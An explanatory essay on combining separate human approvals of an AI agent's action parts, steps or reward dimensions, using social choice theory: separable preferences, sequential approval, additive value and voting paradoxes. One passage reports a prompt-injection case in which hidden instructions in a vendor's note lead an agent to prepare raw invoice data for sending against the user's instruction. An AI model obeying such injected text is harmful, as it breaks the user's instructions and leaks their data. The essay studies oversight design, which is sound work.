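# Combining separate human approvals of the parts of an AI system's action or of its reward dimensions

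## What does it mean to approve an AI system's action in parts?

People who supervise AI systems often approve their work in pieces. They approve or reject each step proposed by an agent (a language model that can act through tools, for instance by running commands, changing files or sending messages), or they score an answer separately for safety, helpfulness and accuracy. Some rule then combines the separate verdicts into a decision about the whole. Each approval can be sensible and the combined outcome can still be one that nobody wants. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgments into one decision, have worked on closely related problems since the 1950s. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the people who train AI systems should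 draw on this theory.

Suppose an agent manages storage for a company that has two copies of an archive, A and B, and needs only one. The agent asks to delete copy A, and the person on duty agrees because copy B will remain. The agent then asks to delete copy B. If the person has forgotten the first request, or a colleague has taken over the shift, the reviewer approves again, assuming that copy A still exists. Either deletion alone would be harmless, but together they destroy the archive. Each approval was reasonable given what the reviewer knew at the time, but nobody was asked whether to delete both copies.

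Each deletion is a *part* of the action, meaning a component that someone can accept or refuse on its own. A *separate approval* is a verdict on one part without a verdict on the whole. A *whole-action judgment* is a verdict on the complete action, here "delete both". The *default* is what happens if every part is refused, which here means both copies stay. To *endorse* an action, in the ordinary sense, is to prefer it to the default.

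The default is somewhat less clear in real systems. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's software kit for building agents, describes how a rejected request sends a message back to the model and the run continues. Refusal therefore stops only that request, and the agent may then propose something different. For a written answer, the default is even less clear. It could be silence, a polite refusal or an older model's answer, so someone has to specify which.

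### Parts, steps and dimensions

There are three common ways to cut up a judgment, and current systems use all of them.

One way is to divide the action itself into parts that are presented for approval together. In OpenAI's kit, an agent's turn may contain several tool calls that need permission. The run pauses at the end of the turn, the software returns the pending calls as a list, and the application approves or rejects them one by one. Calls with a decision can go ahead while the others wait. The boundaries between parts depend partly on how the software is designed. For example, when an agent operates a computer's screen, a single approval can cover a short sequence such as moving the pointer and clicking.

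If a person can approve or reject each part of an action separately, two parts allow four outcomes, and ten parts allow 1,024. The agent proposed only the outcome in which every part is approved, so a mixed set of verdicts selects an outcome it did not propose. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) treats approving A and rejecting B as creating a duty to finish A and a duty to leave B undone. That is a sound reading of consent when A and B are unrelated, but it can fail when they are related. For example, an agent might propose to cancel an old insurance policy and buy a new one, and the user might approve the cancellation but reject the purchase because of its price. If the agent follows both verdicts literally, the user ends up uninsured, which the agent never proposed and the user probably doesn't want.

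Agents that work through a long task more often divide the judgment by step. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found 15 that pause at run time for a person's approval, mostly on one command or call at a time. A single instruction to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of these requests. Systems ask during the task because an agent's sub-goals emerge as it works, so the user cannot list every permission in advance. Wang and colleagues also say step-by-step approval gives a strong security guarantee, because no sensitive action goes ahead without explicit consent.

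That guarantee covers each action separately, but not their combined effect. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's instruction to share only totals. Hossain and colleagues distinguish *local* violations, which a reviewer can see in the request itself, from *cumulative* ones, which a reviewer can see only by relating the request to earlier steps. The second deletion in the archive case is cumulative in this sense.

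In the archive case, a reviewer who knows that copy A is already gone will refuse the next request, because only one copy is left. When both requests sit in the same list, even a reviewer who knows all the facts must decide one while guessing how the other will be decided, unless the same person decides both. Division by step can therefore be safer than division by part, but only when the reviewer knows what has already happened.

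Some systems ask the user to approve a whole plan as well as individual actions. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype in which the user first edits and accepts a complete plan, then gives a yes or no to single actions that are irreversible or potentially harmful. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which the user approves a plan before the agent edits any source file, and can then choose to review each edit as well. In its Manual mode, the agent stops before most file edits, shell commands and network actions, and Anthropic says the permission prompt shows what the agent is about to do, followed by the user's options. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in recent versions instead start by default in "auto mode", where a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions as they come up and before they run.

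The remaining division is by *reward dimension*, a single quality, such as safety or helpfulness, on which people score an output separately. This division is used mainly in training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard method for making language models useful and inoffensive, people pick which of two outputs they prefer for the same prompt. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives any output a numerical score, to match these choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards outputs that score highly. In this basic form, people judge whole outputs. Conitzer and colleagues also describe variants in which people rate attributes such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and training has to optimise for all of these ratings together.

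A *rubric* divides the judgment more finely. It is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a judge (often another language model) uses to check an output. Each *criterion* is a yes/no requirement. For example, a rubric for answers about a child's fever might give four points for naming the signs that call for a doctor, two for a correct dose of medicine and one for plain language. If the combining rule adds the points, an answer with a wrong dose can still get five out of seven. Letting success on some criteria make up for failure on another is called *compensation*. A *conjunctive rule* would give credit only if the answer met every criterion in the group.

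### Who judges which piece

However the judgment is divided, the same people may judge every part, or different people may judge different parts.

When the same people judge every part of an action, each of them could also judge the whole. The simplest case is a single user who answers all of an agent's prompts. In a group, each member gives a verdict on each part, and the group needs a rule for combining the verdicts. A natural choice is *part-by-part majority*, which accepts every part that more than half of the voters approve. The majority that approves one part may consist of different people from the majority that approves another.

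When an organisation splits work by expertise or by shift, different people judge different parts of an action. For example, a security engineer may rule on the network connection and an accountant on the payment, or one team of raters may score answers for safety while another scores them for helpfulness. There may then be no one who has seen the complete action. Designers sometimes intend this. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends giving a separate reviewer the exact proposed action and only as much context as the evaluation needs. This keeps the reviewer focused on the request and is a reasonable precaution against an overly persuasive agent. Its value depends on someone correctly identifying the necessary context, which in the archive case is what happens to the other copy.

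Combining judgments across qualities is a different operation from combining them across people, even though the arithmetic may look the same. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) call weighing several values or moral considerations in one evaluation *moral aggregation*, and pooling the views of several people *social aggregation*. They argue that pooling people's views cannot replace weighing values and only moves the weighing elsewhere, often where it is hard to see. For example, averaging raters' safety scores does not determine how much safety should count against helpfulness.

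The two operations share some theory. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating ethical principles as voters. In their sketch, a system would learn to rate responses by each principle individually, and would separately learn how to combine those ratings into an overall one. On that view, even a single person with several standards has to combine something like votes, so results about voting may apply to them.

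### Separable preferences

A verdict on one part of an action always rests on some assumption about the other parts. Someone who approves deleting copy A may assume that copy B will be kept or that it will be deleted, or may not have thought about copy B at all. The recorded "yes" is the same in each case. Whether this loss of information matters depends on the person's preferences.

Preferences are *separable* when what a person wants on one part does not depend on how the other parts turn out. Suppose an agent offers to rename a folder of photographs and to mute a calendar reminder, and the user wants each done whether or not the other is. It then doesn't matter what the user assumes about one part when approving the other, so two separate approvals give the agent all the information it needs. In the archive case, the owner wants copy A deleted if copy B is kept, but kept if copy B is deleted.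 These preferences are not separable, and "do you want copy A deleted?" has no answer until someone specifies what will happen to B.

The parts of an action can also be worth more together than apart. For example, a traveller may want a hotel room on an island only with a ferry ticket, and the ferry ticket only with the room. If the traveller judges each booking assuming the other won't happen, they will refuse both and miss a trip worth taking. Separate verdicts can therefore block good combinations as well as allow bad ones, although the bad ones get more attention in writing about agent safety.

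Reward dimensions can depend on each other in the same way. A confident tone improves a true answer but makes a false one more dangerous. A rater who must score confidence without knowing whether the answer is accurate is in much the same position as the reviewer who cannot see the other copy.

### Four senses of "no one endorses it"

The complaint that "no one endorses" a combined result can mean several things, some far more serious than others. Suppose an agent books a meeting for two colleagues. One prefers 9 a.m. and the other 4 p.m., but both would accept noon over the default, which is no meeting.

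- **It is no one's first choice.** The agent books noon. Neither colleague would have picked it, and both are content.
- **No one finds it better than the default.** The agent books a Saturday, and both would rather not meet at all.
- **Everyone prefers some other available outcome.** The agent books noon in a rented room although an equally good office room is free. Both still prefer this to no meeting, but both would prefer the free room.
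- **Everyone ranks it last.** The agent books three o'clock on Sunday morning in the rented room, and neither colleague can find a worse option on the list.

Only the last three are clearly failures. When people want different things, a fair compromise is often nobody's first choice, and a rule that could never choose such an outcome would always have to give someone their first choice. The Saturday booking can't be defended as a compromise, because refusing everything would have been better for both colleagues.

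The rented room is a *Pareto-dominated* outcome, meaning that another available outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. It would be dominated even if only one colleague cared about the rent and the other were indifferent. When everyone strictly prefers the same alternative, as here, a rule that picks the dominated outcome also violates a very modest requirement. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 impossibility theorem began modern social choice theory, required that if every individual prefers one option to another, the group must rank it higher too.

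These senses overlap. If there are no ties, an outcome that everyone ranks last is worse for everyone than any alternative, including the default (unless it is the default). The reverse does not hold, because an outcome can be better than the default for everyone and still waste something everyone values, as in the rented room example.

When an agent has only one user, missing that user's first choice among the available outcomes means that everyone involved prefers a different outcome, and no one else's wishes could justify the result. The archive's owner would most like to keep one copy, would accept keeping two, and ranks losing both last.

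## When can one person's separate approvals be combined?

A single reviewer who knows what they want and answers honestly can still approve parts that together produce an outcome they don't want. Let v be the value the archive's owner puts on deleting neither copy, one copy or both, with v(neither) = 0, v(A) = v(B) = 1 and v(both) = −10. Each deletion gains 1 compared with deleting nothing, so an owner who considers the two requests separately approves both. The two gains add up to 2, but the owner gets −10.

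The gap between these figures is the *interaction*, the amount by which the value of two parts together differs from the sum of their separate values:

v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither) = −10 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −12

Deleting copy A is worth 1 while copy B exists and −11 once B is gone, a drop of 12. The size of this interaction depends on numbers invented for the illustration, but any numbers consistent with the owner's ranking give a negative interaction, because losing B turns the deletion of A from an improvement into a harm.

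A positive interaction can cause the reverse error, as with the two bookings for the island trip. Suppose staying at home is worth 0, a hotel room without a ferry ticket −1, a ticket without a room −1, and both together 5. The interaction is then 5 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 7. A person who judges each booking alone would refuse both and lose a trip worth 5.

Interaction between parts is often harmless. If two parts are worth 3 each separately and 4 together, the interaction is −2, but approving both is still right. Combining separate approvals goes wrong when the interaction is large enough to reverse a verdict, and whether it is depends on what the reviewer assumed about the other part.

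### What should the reviewer assume about the other parts?

Sometimes accepting more of the other parts of an action never lowers the gain from any one part. Economists call the value of such an action *supermodular*. With two parts, this means that the interaction between them is zero or positive. When the value is supermodular, the reviewer can safely judge each part against the default, as if no other part were going to be accepted.

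To prove this, we can add the approved parts to the default one at a time, in any order. The first part adds exactly the gain the reviewer judged, which is zero or more. Each later part adds at least the gain the reviewer judged, because the parts already in place can only raise it. Every gain is therefore zero or more, so the combined outcome is at least as good as the default.

Someone who follows this rule will never accept a bad combination, but may reject a good one. For example, the island trip is supermodular, and a traveller who follows the rule would turn it down even though the whole trip is worth taking.

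For other parts, accepting one can reduce the gain from another but never raise it. The value is then *submodular*, as in the archive example. Here the reviewer should judge each part assuming that all the other proposed parts will go ahead. This is the least favourable case for that part, so adding an approved part never lowers the value, whichever of the others go ahead. Adding the approved parts one at a time therefore gives a result that is again at least as good as the default.

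In the archive example, an owner who assumes in each decision that the other copy will be deleted refuses to delete either one. This avoids the disaster of losing both copies but misses the best outcome, which was to delete one.

The guarantee is stronger if the reviewer approves every part on the assumption that suits the case. The whole action is then at least as good as the default and every other selection of parts, because adding the missing parts to any smaller selection never makes things worse.

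Using the wrong assumption removes the protection. Suppose the trip is slightly overpriced, so both bookings together are worth −1 and either alone is worth −5. If the traveller judges each booking assuming the other will go ahead, they will approve both, because each raises the value from −5 to −1, and they will end up with a holiday that is worse than staying at home.

Asking both questions about each part doesn't fully solve this. For example, three parts might be worth 1 each alone, −10 in any pair and −5 all together. Each part is an improvement whether none or all of the others happen, so the reviewer approves all three, and the result is worth −5. Adding a second part lowers the value but adding the third raises it, so the value is neither supermodular nor submodular.

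Checking the conditions directly is impractical for an action with many parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and each pair must be checked against 256 settings of the other eight parts, which makes 11,520 comparisons. The conditions are therefore useful mainly when the relation between the parts is obvious. Backup copies make one another less valuable, as do overlapping insurance policies, while a room and the ticket to reach it make each other more valuable. An agent's plan will often contain both kinds of relation, and then neither rule covers the whole plan.

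### Approving each part in turn

There is a way to avoid guessing about the other parts. Suppose the agent presents its parts in turn, the reviewer knows everything accepted so far, and a refusal leaves things as they stand. Each approval then compares two complete outcomes, the present one and the present one with the new part added. If the accepted steps lead from the default x₀ through x₁ and x₂ to a final outcome xₖ, the gains add up to

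[v(x₁) − v(x₀)] + [v(x₂) − v(x₁)] + … + [v(xₖ) − v(xₖ₋₁)] = v(xₖ) − v(x₀)

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The reviewer accepted only steps with a gain of zero or more, so the final outcome can't be worse than the default. This holds whatever the interactions are. In the archive, the owner accepts the first deletion, which raises the value from 0 to 1, and refuses the second, which would lower it to −10. This happens to be the best available result.

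On the island trip, the room alone is worth −1, so a traveller who judges it as if nothing more will follow refuses it, then refuses the ferry, and misses the outcome worth 5. A traveller who accepts the room expecting to get a ferry ticket can reach that outcome. But if the ferry then sells out, this traveller is left with a room worth −1, so looking ahead gives up the guarantee.

The order of the requests matters too. Suppose A alone is worth 2, B alone is worth 3 and the two together are worth 1. If the agent proposes A first, the reviewer accepts it, then refuses B and ends with 2. If the agent proposes B first, the reviewer accepts it, then refuses A and ends with 3. So whoever sets the order has some control over the result, although they can't leave a consistent and fully informed reviewer worse off than the default.

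Summing the gains assumes that the reviewer's preferences are consistent in the sense of being *transitive*: someone who prefers x₁ to x₀ and x₂ to x₁ must also prefer x₂ to x₀. People's preferences may not follow this rule, even though numbers always do. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man attached to a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can stay where he is or advance by one setting, and he can never go back. Each advance pays him $10,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to take the money and advance. By setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0.

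He knows his present setting at every step, and every approval is sincere. He prefers each setting from 1 to 1,000 to the one before it, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. No set of values can represent these preferences, because each setting would need a higher number than the one before, and setting 0 would need a higher number than setting 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for cases like this, where each choice seems to serve a person's concerns but the series of choices doesn't.

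A defender of transitivity can reply that the man has made a mistake. Two settings that feel the same when he compares them directly may still differ, and he may discover this if he can tell one of them, but not the other, apart from a third setting. On that view, some of the steps took away more than $10,000 worth of comfort without his noticing, and his approvals of those steps were errors. Quinn instead took the preferences as given and argued that a reasonable plan made at the start, with correct expectations about what would follow, still binds the man later, so he should choose a stopping point and keep to it. A chapter on procrastination, *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010), goes further and argues that having intransitive preferences, or choosing from them, isn't irrational.

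On all of these views, separate approvals carry the same practical danger. For example, an assistant might offer a user a small discount each week for sharing one more minor detail with advertisers. No single detail matters much, so the user accepts every week and may end up with an exposure they would never have chosen. A partial remedy is to compare each proposed state with the default as well as with the state before it. The self-torturer would then refuse any setting he likes less than 0, so he wouldn't end up below the default even if his preferences are intransitive. But he may still go well past the settings he would have liked best, stopping only when the money barely makes up for the pain.

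### Yes/no verdicts need less than sums

The rules so far mostly ensure that a person does no worse than the default. If the person's preferences about each individual part don't depend on the other parts (*single-part separability*), separate yes/no verdicts even select the person's favourite among all available outcomes.

This is because we can turn any other outcome into the one the verdicts selected by switching the parts on which the two differ, one at a time. Each switch moves a part to the setting that the person prefers regardless of the rest, so no switch makes the outcome worse. The selected outcome is therefore at least as good as any other. This argument assumes that the person's preferences are transitive, but it doesn't require numerical scores. It also covers only one person, and a group whose members all have separable preferences can still choose badly.

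One choice can depend on another without the reverse being true. Beveridge and Calaway (2018), in *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters*, describe a shopper who ranks burgers with buns first, then burgers alone, then neither, then buns alone. She wants burgers whether or not she gets buns, so she can answer a separate question about burgers. But she wants buns only if she gets burgers, so she needs to settle the burgers before she can answer a question about buns.

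Single-part separability is enough when the person can have everything they approve, but it may not be when they have to choose between parts. Suppose a user would welcome a desk lamp, a fan and an air conditioner, each regardless of whether they get the other two. If they can have all three, three separate approvals give the right result. But if the budget covers only one of the lamp and the fan, the user prefers the fan if there is no air conditioner and the lamp if there is one. Each item is separable, but the lamp and fan as a pair are not, because the user's ranking of outcomes for that pair depends on the air conditioner.

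Beveridge and Calaway define separability for sets of parts in this way. *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (Bjorkman, Gravelle and Hodge, 2018) tests a set by fixing the outcome on every part outside it and checking how the person ranks the outcomes within it. The set passes if the ranking stays the same however the outside parts are fixed. If every set of parts passes, the preferences satisfy a condition named after the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, which requires that adding the same further parts to two selections never changes which one the person prefers.

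Totaling the points in a rubric, or adding a safety score to a helpfulness score in training, requires an even stronger condition called *additive value*, in which each part contributes a fixed amount whatever the others do. If two parts are worth 1 each alone and 5 together, a person wants each part whether or not they get the other, so separate yes/no approvals work. But the separate values add up to only 2, so if the pair costs 3, someone relying on the sum would turn down a purchase worth 5.

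It is natural to expect that once every set of parts is separable, some choice of numbers must add up correctly. For yes/no parts this is false. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that it can fail with five parts. To build an example of the kind they found, give parts A, B, C, D and E the weights 10, 20, 3, 13 and 6, and let the person rank selections by total weight. Four comparisons between selections with no part in common come out tied, and the person breaks the ties as follows:

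- A and C over D (13 each)
- A and D over B and C (23 each)
- C and D over A and E (16 each)
- B and E over A, C and D (26 each)

The person breaks each tie in the same way when the same further parts appear on both sides, so every set of parts remains separable. A, C and D appear twice each, and B and E once each, across the four preferred selections and also across the four that the person ranked lower. The two groups therefore have the same total, whatever numbers someone assigns to the five parts. But the person strictly prefers the first selection in every line, so no additive value can represent these preferences.

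Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, explains that additivity requires preferences to satisfy a series of "cancellation conditions". Each condition rules out a pattern like the one above, where everything cancels but strict preferences remain. A finite number of these conditions is enough for actions of any given size, but no finite list is enough for actions of every size. In the five-part example, failing these conditions does little practical damage, since the weights are right everywhere except on exact ties. A strong interaction like the archive's is a much more serious obstacle to adding scores.

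Reward dimensions such as safety often come in degrees, and for them there is a more encouraging result. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that a person's ranking has an additive representation under these conditions:

- At least three dimensions matter to the person.
- Each dimension varies over a continuous range, such as an interval, with no gaps.
- The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, so that tiny changes in an output never cause a sudden jump in its place.
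- Every set of dimensions is separable from the rest.

Each dimension then has a function such that adding the functions' values reproduces the ranking. The functions are unique, except that each one's zero point and their common unit can be chosen freely.

In 1968 another economist, Terence Gorman, showed that much less checking is needed. If two overlapping sets of dimensions are separable, and every dimension matters whatever the levels of the others, then the sets formed by combining, intersecting or subtracting the two are also separable. So for safety, helpfulness and accuracy, it is enough to check safety paired with helpfulness, and helpfulness paired with accuracy. This shortcut doesn't work for yes/no parts. Bjorkman and colleagues report that the overlap of two separable sets of such parts is always separable, but sets formed in other ways may not be.

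Three dimensions are required because, with only two, the last condition requires only that more of each dimension is always better or always worse. Many rankings that no sum can represent meet that condition, so theorists need a further one on how trade-offs between the two dimensions relate to each other.

Debreu's theorem also doesn't justify adding the scores that raters give. Suppose a person ranks answers by the product of their scores for safety, helpfulness and accuracy, all of which are positive. This ranking is additive, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. But adding the raw scores can reverse it. If two answers are equally accurate, and the first scores 5 for safety and 1 for helpfulness while the second scores 3 and 2, the second ranks higher by product (6 to 5) but lower by sum (5 to 6). The right functions to add exist, but someone has to find them, and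 they need not be the scores on the rating form.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, set out a formula that keeps separate scores while allowing for interaction. It applies when a person's preferences between gambles on any set of dimensions don't depend on fixed levels of the remaining ones. If each dimension's score uᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight kᵢ, the overall score u satisfies

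1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

The constant K makes the overall score equal 1 when every dimension is at its best. With two dimensions, the formula is u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + Kk₁k₂u₁u₂, where the last term is the interaction. The dimensions reinforce one another if K is positive and undercut one another if it is negative. As K approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary weighted sum. For example, with weights of 0.2 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, K is 15. An answer that is fully safe but useless then scores 0.2, as does one that is fully helpful but unsafe, while an answer that is fully safe and fully helpful scores 1.

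The formula uses one constant for every interaction, so it can't describe someone for whom safety and helpfulness reinforce each other while two other dimensions undercut each other. It also can't describe a reversal, such as a confident tone that improves a true answer but makes a false one worse.

### How common are separable preferences?

With two yes/no parts, only a third of the possible rankings are separable. The two parts produce four outcomes, which a person can rank without ties in 24 ways. In a separable ranking, the person has a preferred setting for each part, which allows four combinations of preferred settings. For each combination, the outcome with both preferred settings must come first and the outcome with neither must come last, leaving two ways to order the middle two outcomes. This gives 8 separable rankings out of 24.

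Three parts with two settings each have eight possible outcomes, which can be strictly ranked in 40,320 ways. For any one choice of preferred settings, the entry *Number of total orders extending inclusion on P({1,...,n})* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives 48 rankings in which switching a part to its preferred setting always improves the outcome. Multiplying by the eight ways to choose the preferred settings gives 384 rankings that are separable part by part, just under 1% of the total.

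Even fewer rankings are separable for every set of parts. OEIS's *Number of comparative probability orderings on n elements* lists only two basic patterns for three parts, which differ in whether the most valued part outranks the other two together. There are six ways to assign the parts to each pattern's places and eight ways to choose the preferred settings, so 96 strict rankings qualify, or about 0.24% of them. With four parts, even the weaker part-by-part condition holds for only about one strict ranking in 778,000.

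Hodge and TerHaar's *Classifying interdependence in multidimensional binary preferences* (2008) shows that the probability that a random ranking has no nontrivial separable set approaches 1 as the number of parts grows. Hodge's *Separable Preferences and Referendum Elections* describes separable preferences as sensitive to small changes. For example, the shopper's preferences would be separable if she ranked buns alone above nothing, but swapping just those last two outcomes makes them nonseparable.

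These counts are weak evidence of how often real people's preferences are separable, because real preferences aren't random rankings. In a random ranking, a person's wish to rename a photo folder is as likely as not to depend on whether a calendar reminder is muted, but most people have no reason to connect the two. The relevant measure is how often people connect the parts they actually have to judge.

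Political scientists have measured this for public policy. Lacy and Niou (2013), in *Nonseparable Preferences and Issue Packaging in Elections*, report a 2004 survey of US citizens that covered twelve issues and paired each with one other. Respondents said, for example, what they wanted to happen to taxes if the government cut education spending by 25%, and what they wanted if it raised education spending by 25%. Anyone whose answer changed had nonseparable preferences on taxes. About 620 people answered most of the pairs, and the results varied enormously:

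| Issue | Other issue | Share whose answer depended on the other issue |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Education spending | 53.9% |
| Medicare spending | Defence spending | 36.1% |
| Immigration | National health care | 24.8% |
| Free trade | Privatising Social Security | 23.5% |
| Same-sex adoption | Same-sex marriage | 8.9% |
| Same-sex marriage | Same-sex adoption | 4.6% |
| Background checks for gun owners | Ban on assault weapons | 3.2% |

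The two issues at the top compete for the same public money, so the high figure makes sense. But people's views on closely related issues can be largely independent. Nearly everyone who took a view on same-sex marriage kept it whatever happened to adoption by same-sex couples.

The figures could overstate or understate how often people's preferences on one issue depend on another. Respondents used a seven-point scale to choose how far taxes should rise or fall, so someone who wanted a 10% rise in one case and a 25% rise in the other counts as nonseparable, even though they would answer a yes/no question about raising taxes the same way both times. Careless answers could also look like dependence. But the survey tested each issue against only one other, so it would have missed any dependence on the remaining ten.

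A person's preference on one question can reverse completely depending on the answer to another. In *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses*, Lacy (2001) studied which party people want to control Congress, given who holds the presidency. According to a second-hand source, the unsigned graduate-student notes in Wikisum's *Lacy*, 18% wanted different parties to control the two and 19% wanted the same party to control both. These people, 37% in total, can't say which party they want in Congress until they know who will be president.

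Lacy's model also predicts that the order of the questions will affect such people's answers. If they are asked about taxes first, they assume that education spending will stay as it is. If they have just called for more education spending, they assume that it will rise, and answer the tax question accordingly. *Errata* (Lacy, 2001), a page of corrections to the article, states that the order changes a person's answer if and only if their preferences on the two issues are nonseparable and the outcome they asked for on the earlier issue differs from the one they would otherwise have assumed. Two survey experiments support the prediction. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (Lacy, 2001) found that nonseparable preferences explained the changes in people's answers, while their political knowledge, partisanship and ideology did not.

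The same thing could easily happen with an agent's permission requests. A user who has just approved one request will probably judge the next as if the first had gone ahead, even if it later fails or someone else cancels it. Dependence may also be more common among permission requests than in the survey, because an agent chooses its steps to serve a single goal, while the survey paired some issues with no obvious connection. Nobody can tell from a log of approvals how much the answers depend on each other, unless the form lets users attach conditions to them.

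## Can a group approve every part of an action that all its members reject?

An agent that manages a company's software proposes to cancel three subscriptions. Each of the three departments relies on a different one of these tools and would benefit from the money saved on the other two. The three department managers vote on each cancellation separately, and each opposes only the loss of their own tool. With Y for yes and N for no, their votes are YYN, YNY and NYY. Every cancellation gets two votes, so part-by-part majority accepts YYY, a combination nobody voted for.

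In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) studied results like this, in which the winning combination gets the fewest votes of any combination. In the managers' case, YYY ties for last place with four other combinations that got no votes. In a larger group, the winner can be the only combination that nobody chose, as in the paper's example with 13 voters and three parts.

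They also found the paradox in a real election. In November 1990, California put 28 statewide propositions to a vote. Images of about 1.8 million Los Angeles County ballots later became available to researchers, and none of these voters had chosen the winning side on all 28 propositions. This is less surprising given that 28 yes/no questions allow about 268 million combinations, and that anyone who skipped a question couldn't match the result. Between 7.1% and 16.3% of voters skipped each proposition.

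Smaller sets of questions are better evidence. Three of the propositions were environmental bond issues, and voters passed the first and third and rejected the second. Fewer than 6% of voters chose that combination, making it the fifth most popular of the eight possible, while 26% voted for all three bonds and 25% voted against all three. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18% of members voted for both. Another 36% supported only the trade agreement, 32% only the budget and 14% neither.

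### The same votes can hide a gain or a loss

A result that nobody voted for may still be a good compromise. Suppose each manager gains 1 from each cancellation they support and loses 1 when their own tool is cancelled. Cancelling all three tools is then worth 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 to each manager, compared with the default of keeping everything. But if each manager loses 3 when their own tool is cancelled, the total is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, and they would all rather keep everything. The managers vote the same way in both cases, so nobody can tell from the votes alone whether the result is good or bad.

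In both cases the managers' preferences are additive, and therefore separable. Separability protects a single person who judges each part separately, but not the members of a group, because each of them also gets parts that only the others wanted.

In Kadane's *On division of the question* (1972), a committee of three votes on three taxes. Each tax takes $1 from a different member and gives 30 cents to each of the other two. Every tax passes by two votes to one, and every member ends up 40 cents poorer. Kadane suggests that the committee's best option may be to adjourn.

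Both examples go wrong because the minority on each part feels more strongly than the majority. Cancelling one tool is worth 1 to two managers and −3 to the third, for a total of −1. If values are additive and the combined action leaves everyone worse off than the default, at least one accepted part must harm its opponents more than it benefits its supporters. This is because the totals for the accepted parts add up to everyone's combined change in value, which is negative.

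A majority vote counts a mild preference as much as a strong one. In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of their 1962 book on constitutional rules, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue that letting people trade votes changes the result only if the minority feels more strongly than the majority. In that case, they argue, both groups can gain a great deal from trading. But a trade can hurt whoever is left out. If two of the managers agree to protect each other's tools, the company cancels only the third manager's tool, an outcome worth 1 to each of the two who traded and −3 to the third.

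### Would a different voting rule help?

In the managers' vote, each cancellation received two votes in favour and one against, so any rule that treats the managers alike and applies the same standard to every part must accept all three cancellations or refuse all three. Refusing them is a mistake if the loss from a cancelled tool is 1, because everyone would have gained from accepting them, but accepting them is a mistake if the loss is 3. The votes are the same in both cases, so no such rule can be right in both.

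Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, generalize this observation. They prove that a rule using only the yes/no votes never selects a Pareto-dominated outcome, whatever separable preferences the voters have, if and only if its outcome always matches at least one voter's complete set of votes.

The proof has two cases. If the outcome matches one voter's votes, it is that voter's favourite, so any change would make that voter worse off and no other outcome can dominate it. If the outcome matches nobody's votes, every voter disagrees with it on at least one part. If each voter cares more about one such part than about all the others together, every voter would prefer the opposite outcome, in which every accepted part fails and every refused part passes. These preferences are separable and fit the votes, so the rule cannot guarantee an undominated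 outcome. In the managers' case, the opposite of YYY is NNN, the default.

Özkal-Sanver and Sanver then show that no rule that treats voters alike and applies one standard to every part can pass this test if there are at least three parts or an even number of voters. With two parts and an odd number of voters, part-by-part majority is the only such rule that passes. It passes because a majority of voters agrees with the result on each part, and any two majorities share at least one voter, who gets everything they voted for.

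It might seem that giving some voters more weight, or using different standards for different parts, would solve the problem. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, prove that it doesn't. Their theorem holds under these conditions:

- Voters may have any separable ranking of the outcomes, without ties.
- The rule for each part uses only the voters' rankings of the options for that part.
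- There are at least three parts, or at least two parts of which one has three or more options.

Under these conditions, only a *dictatorship*, in which the same voter's favourite option wins on every part, never selects a Pareto-dominated outcome. An organisation could still select a dominated outcome if it gave its security team two votes, or if it required a two-thirds majority for payments and a simple majority for everything else.

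The second condition matters because it shows that the fault lies in how the rule combines the verdicts. Benoît and Kornhauser describe a rule that collects the same separate votes but keeps each voter's answers together, then selects the most common complete set. This rule never selects a dominated outcome, because the winner is always some voter's favourite, but it can still leave most voters worse off. If the rule broke the managers' three-way tie in favour of YYN, and a lost tool counted as a loss of 3, one manager would gain 2 and the other two would each lose 2.

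Voting on each part separately can produce a very poor result when parts have more than two options. In one of Benoît and Kornhauser's examples, voters fill two posts, with three candidates for each, and the candidate with the most votes wins each post. Everyone has separable preferences, yet every voter ranks the winning pair seventh out of the nine possible pairs. About half of the voters rank another pair second, and nobody ranks it below fourth.

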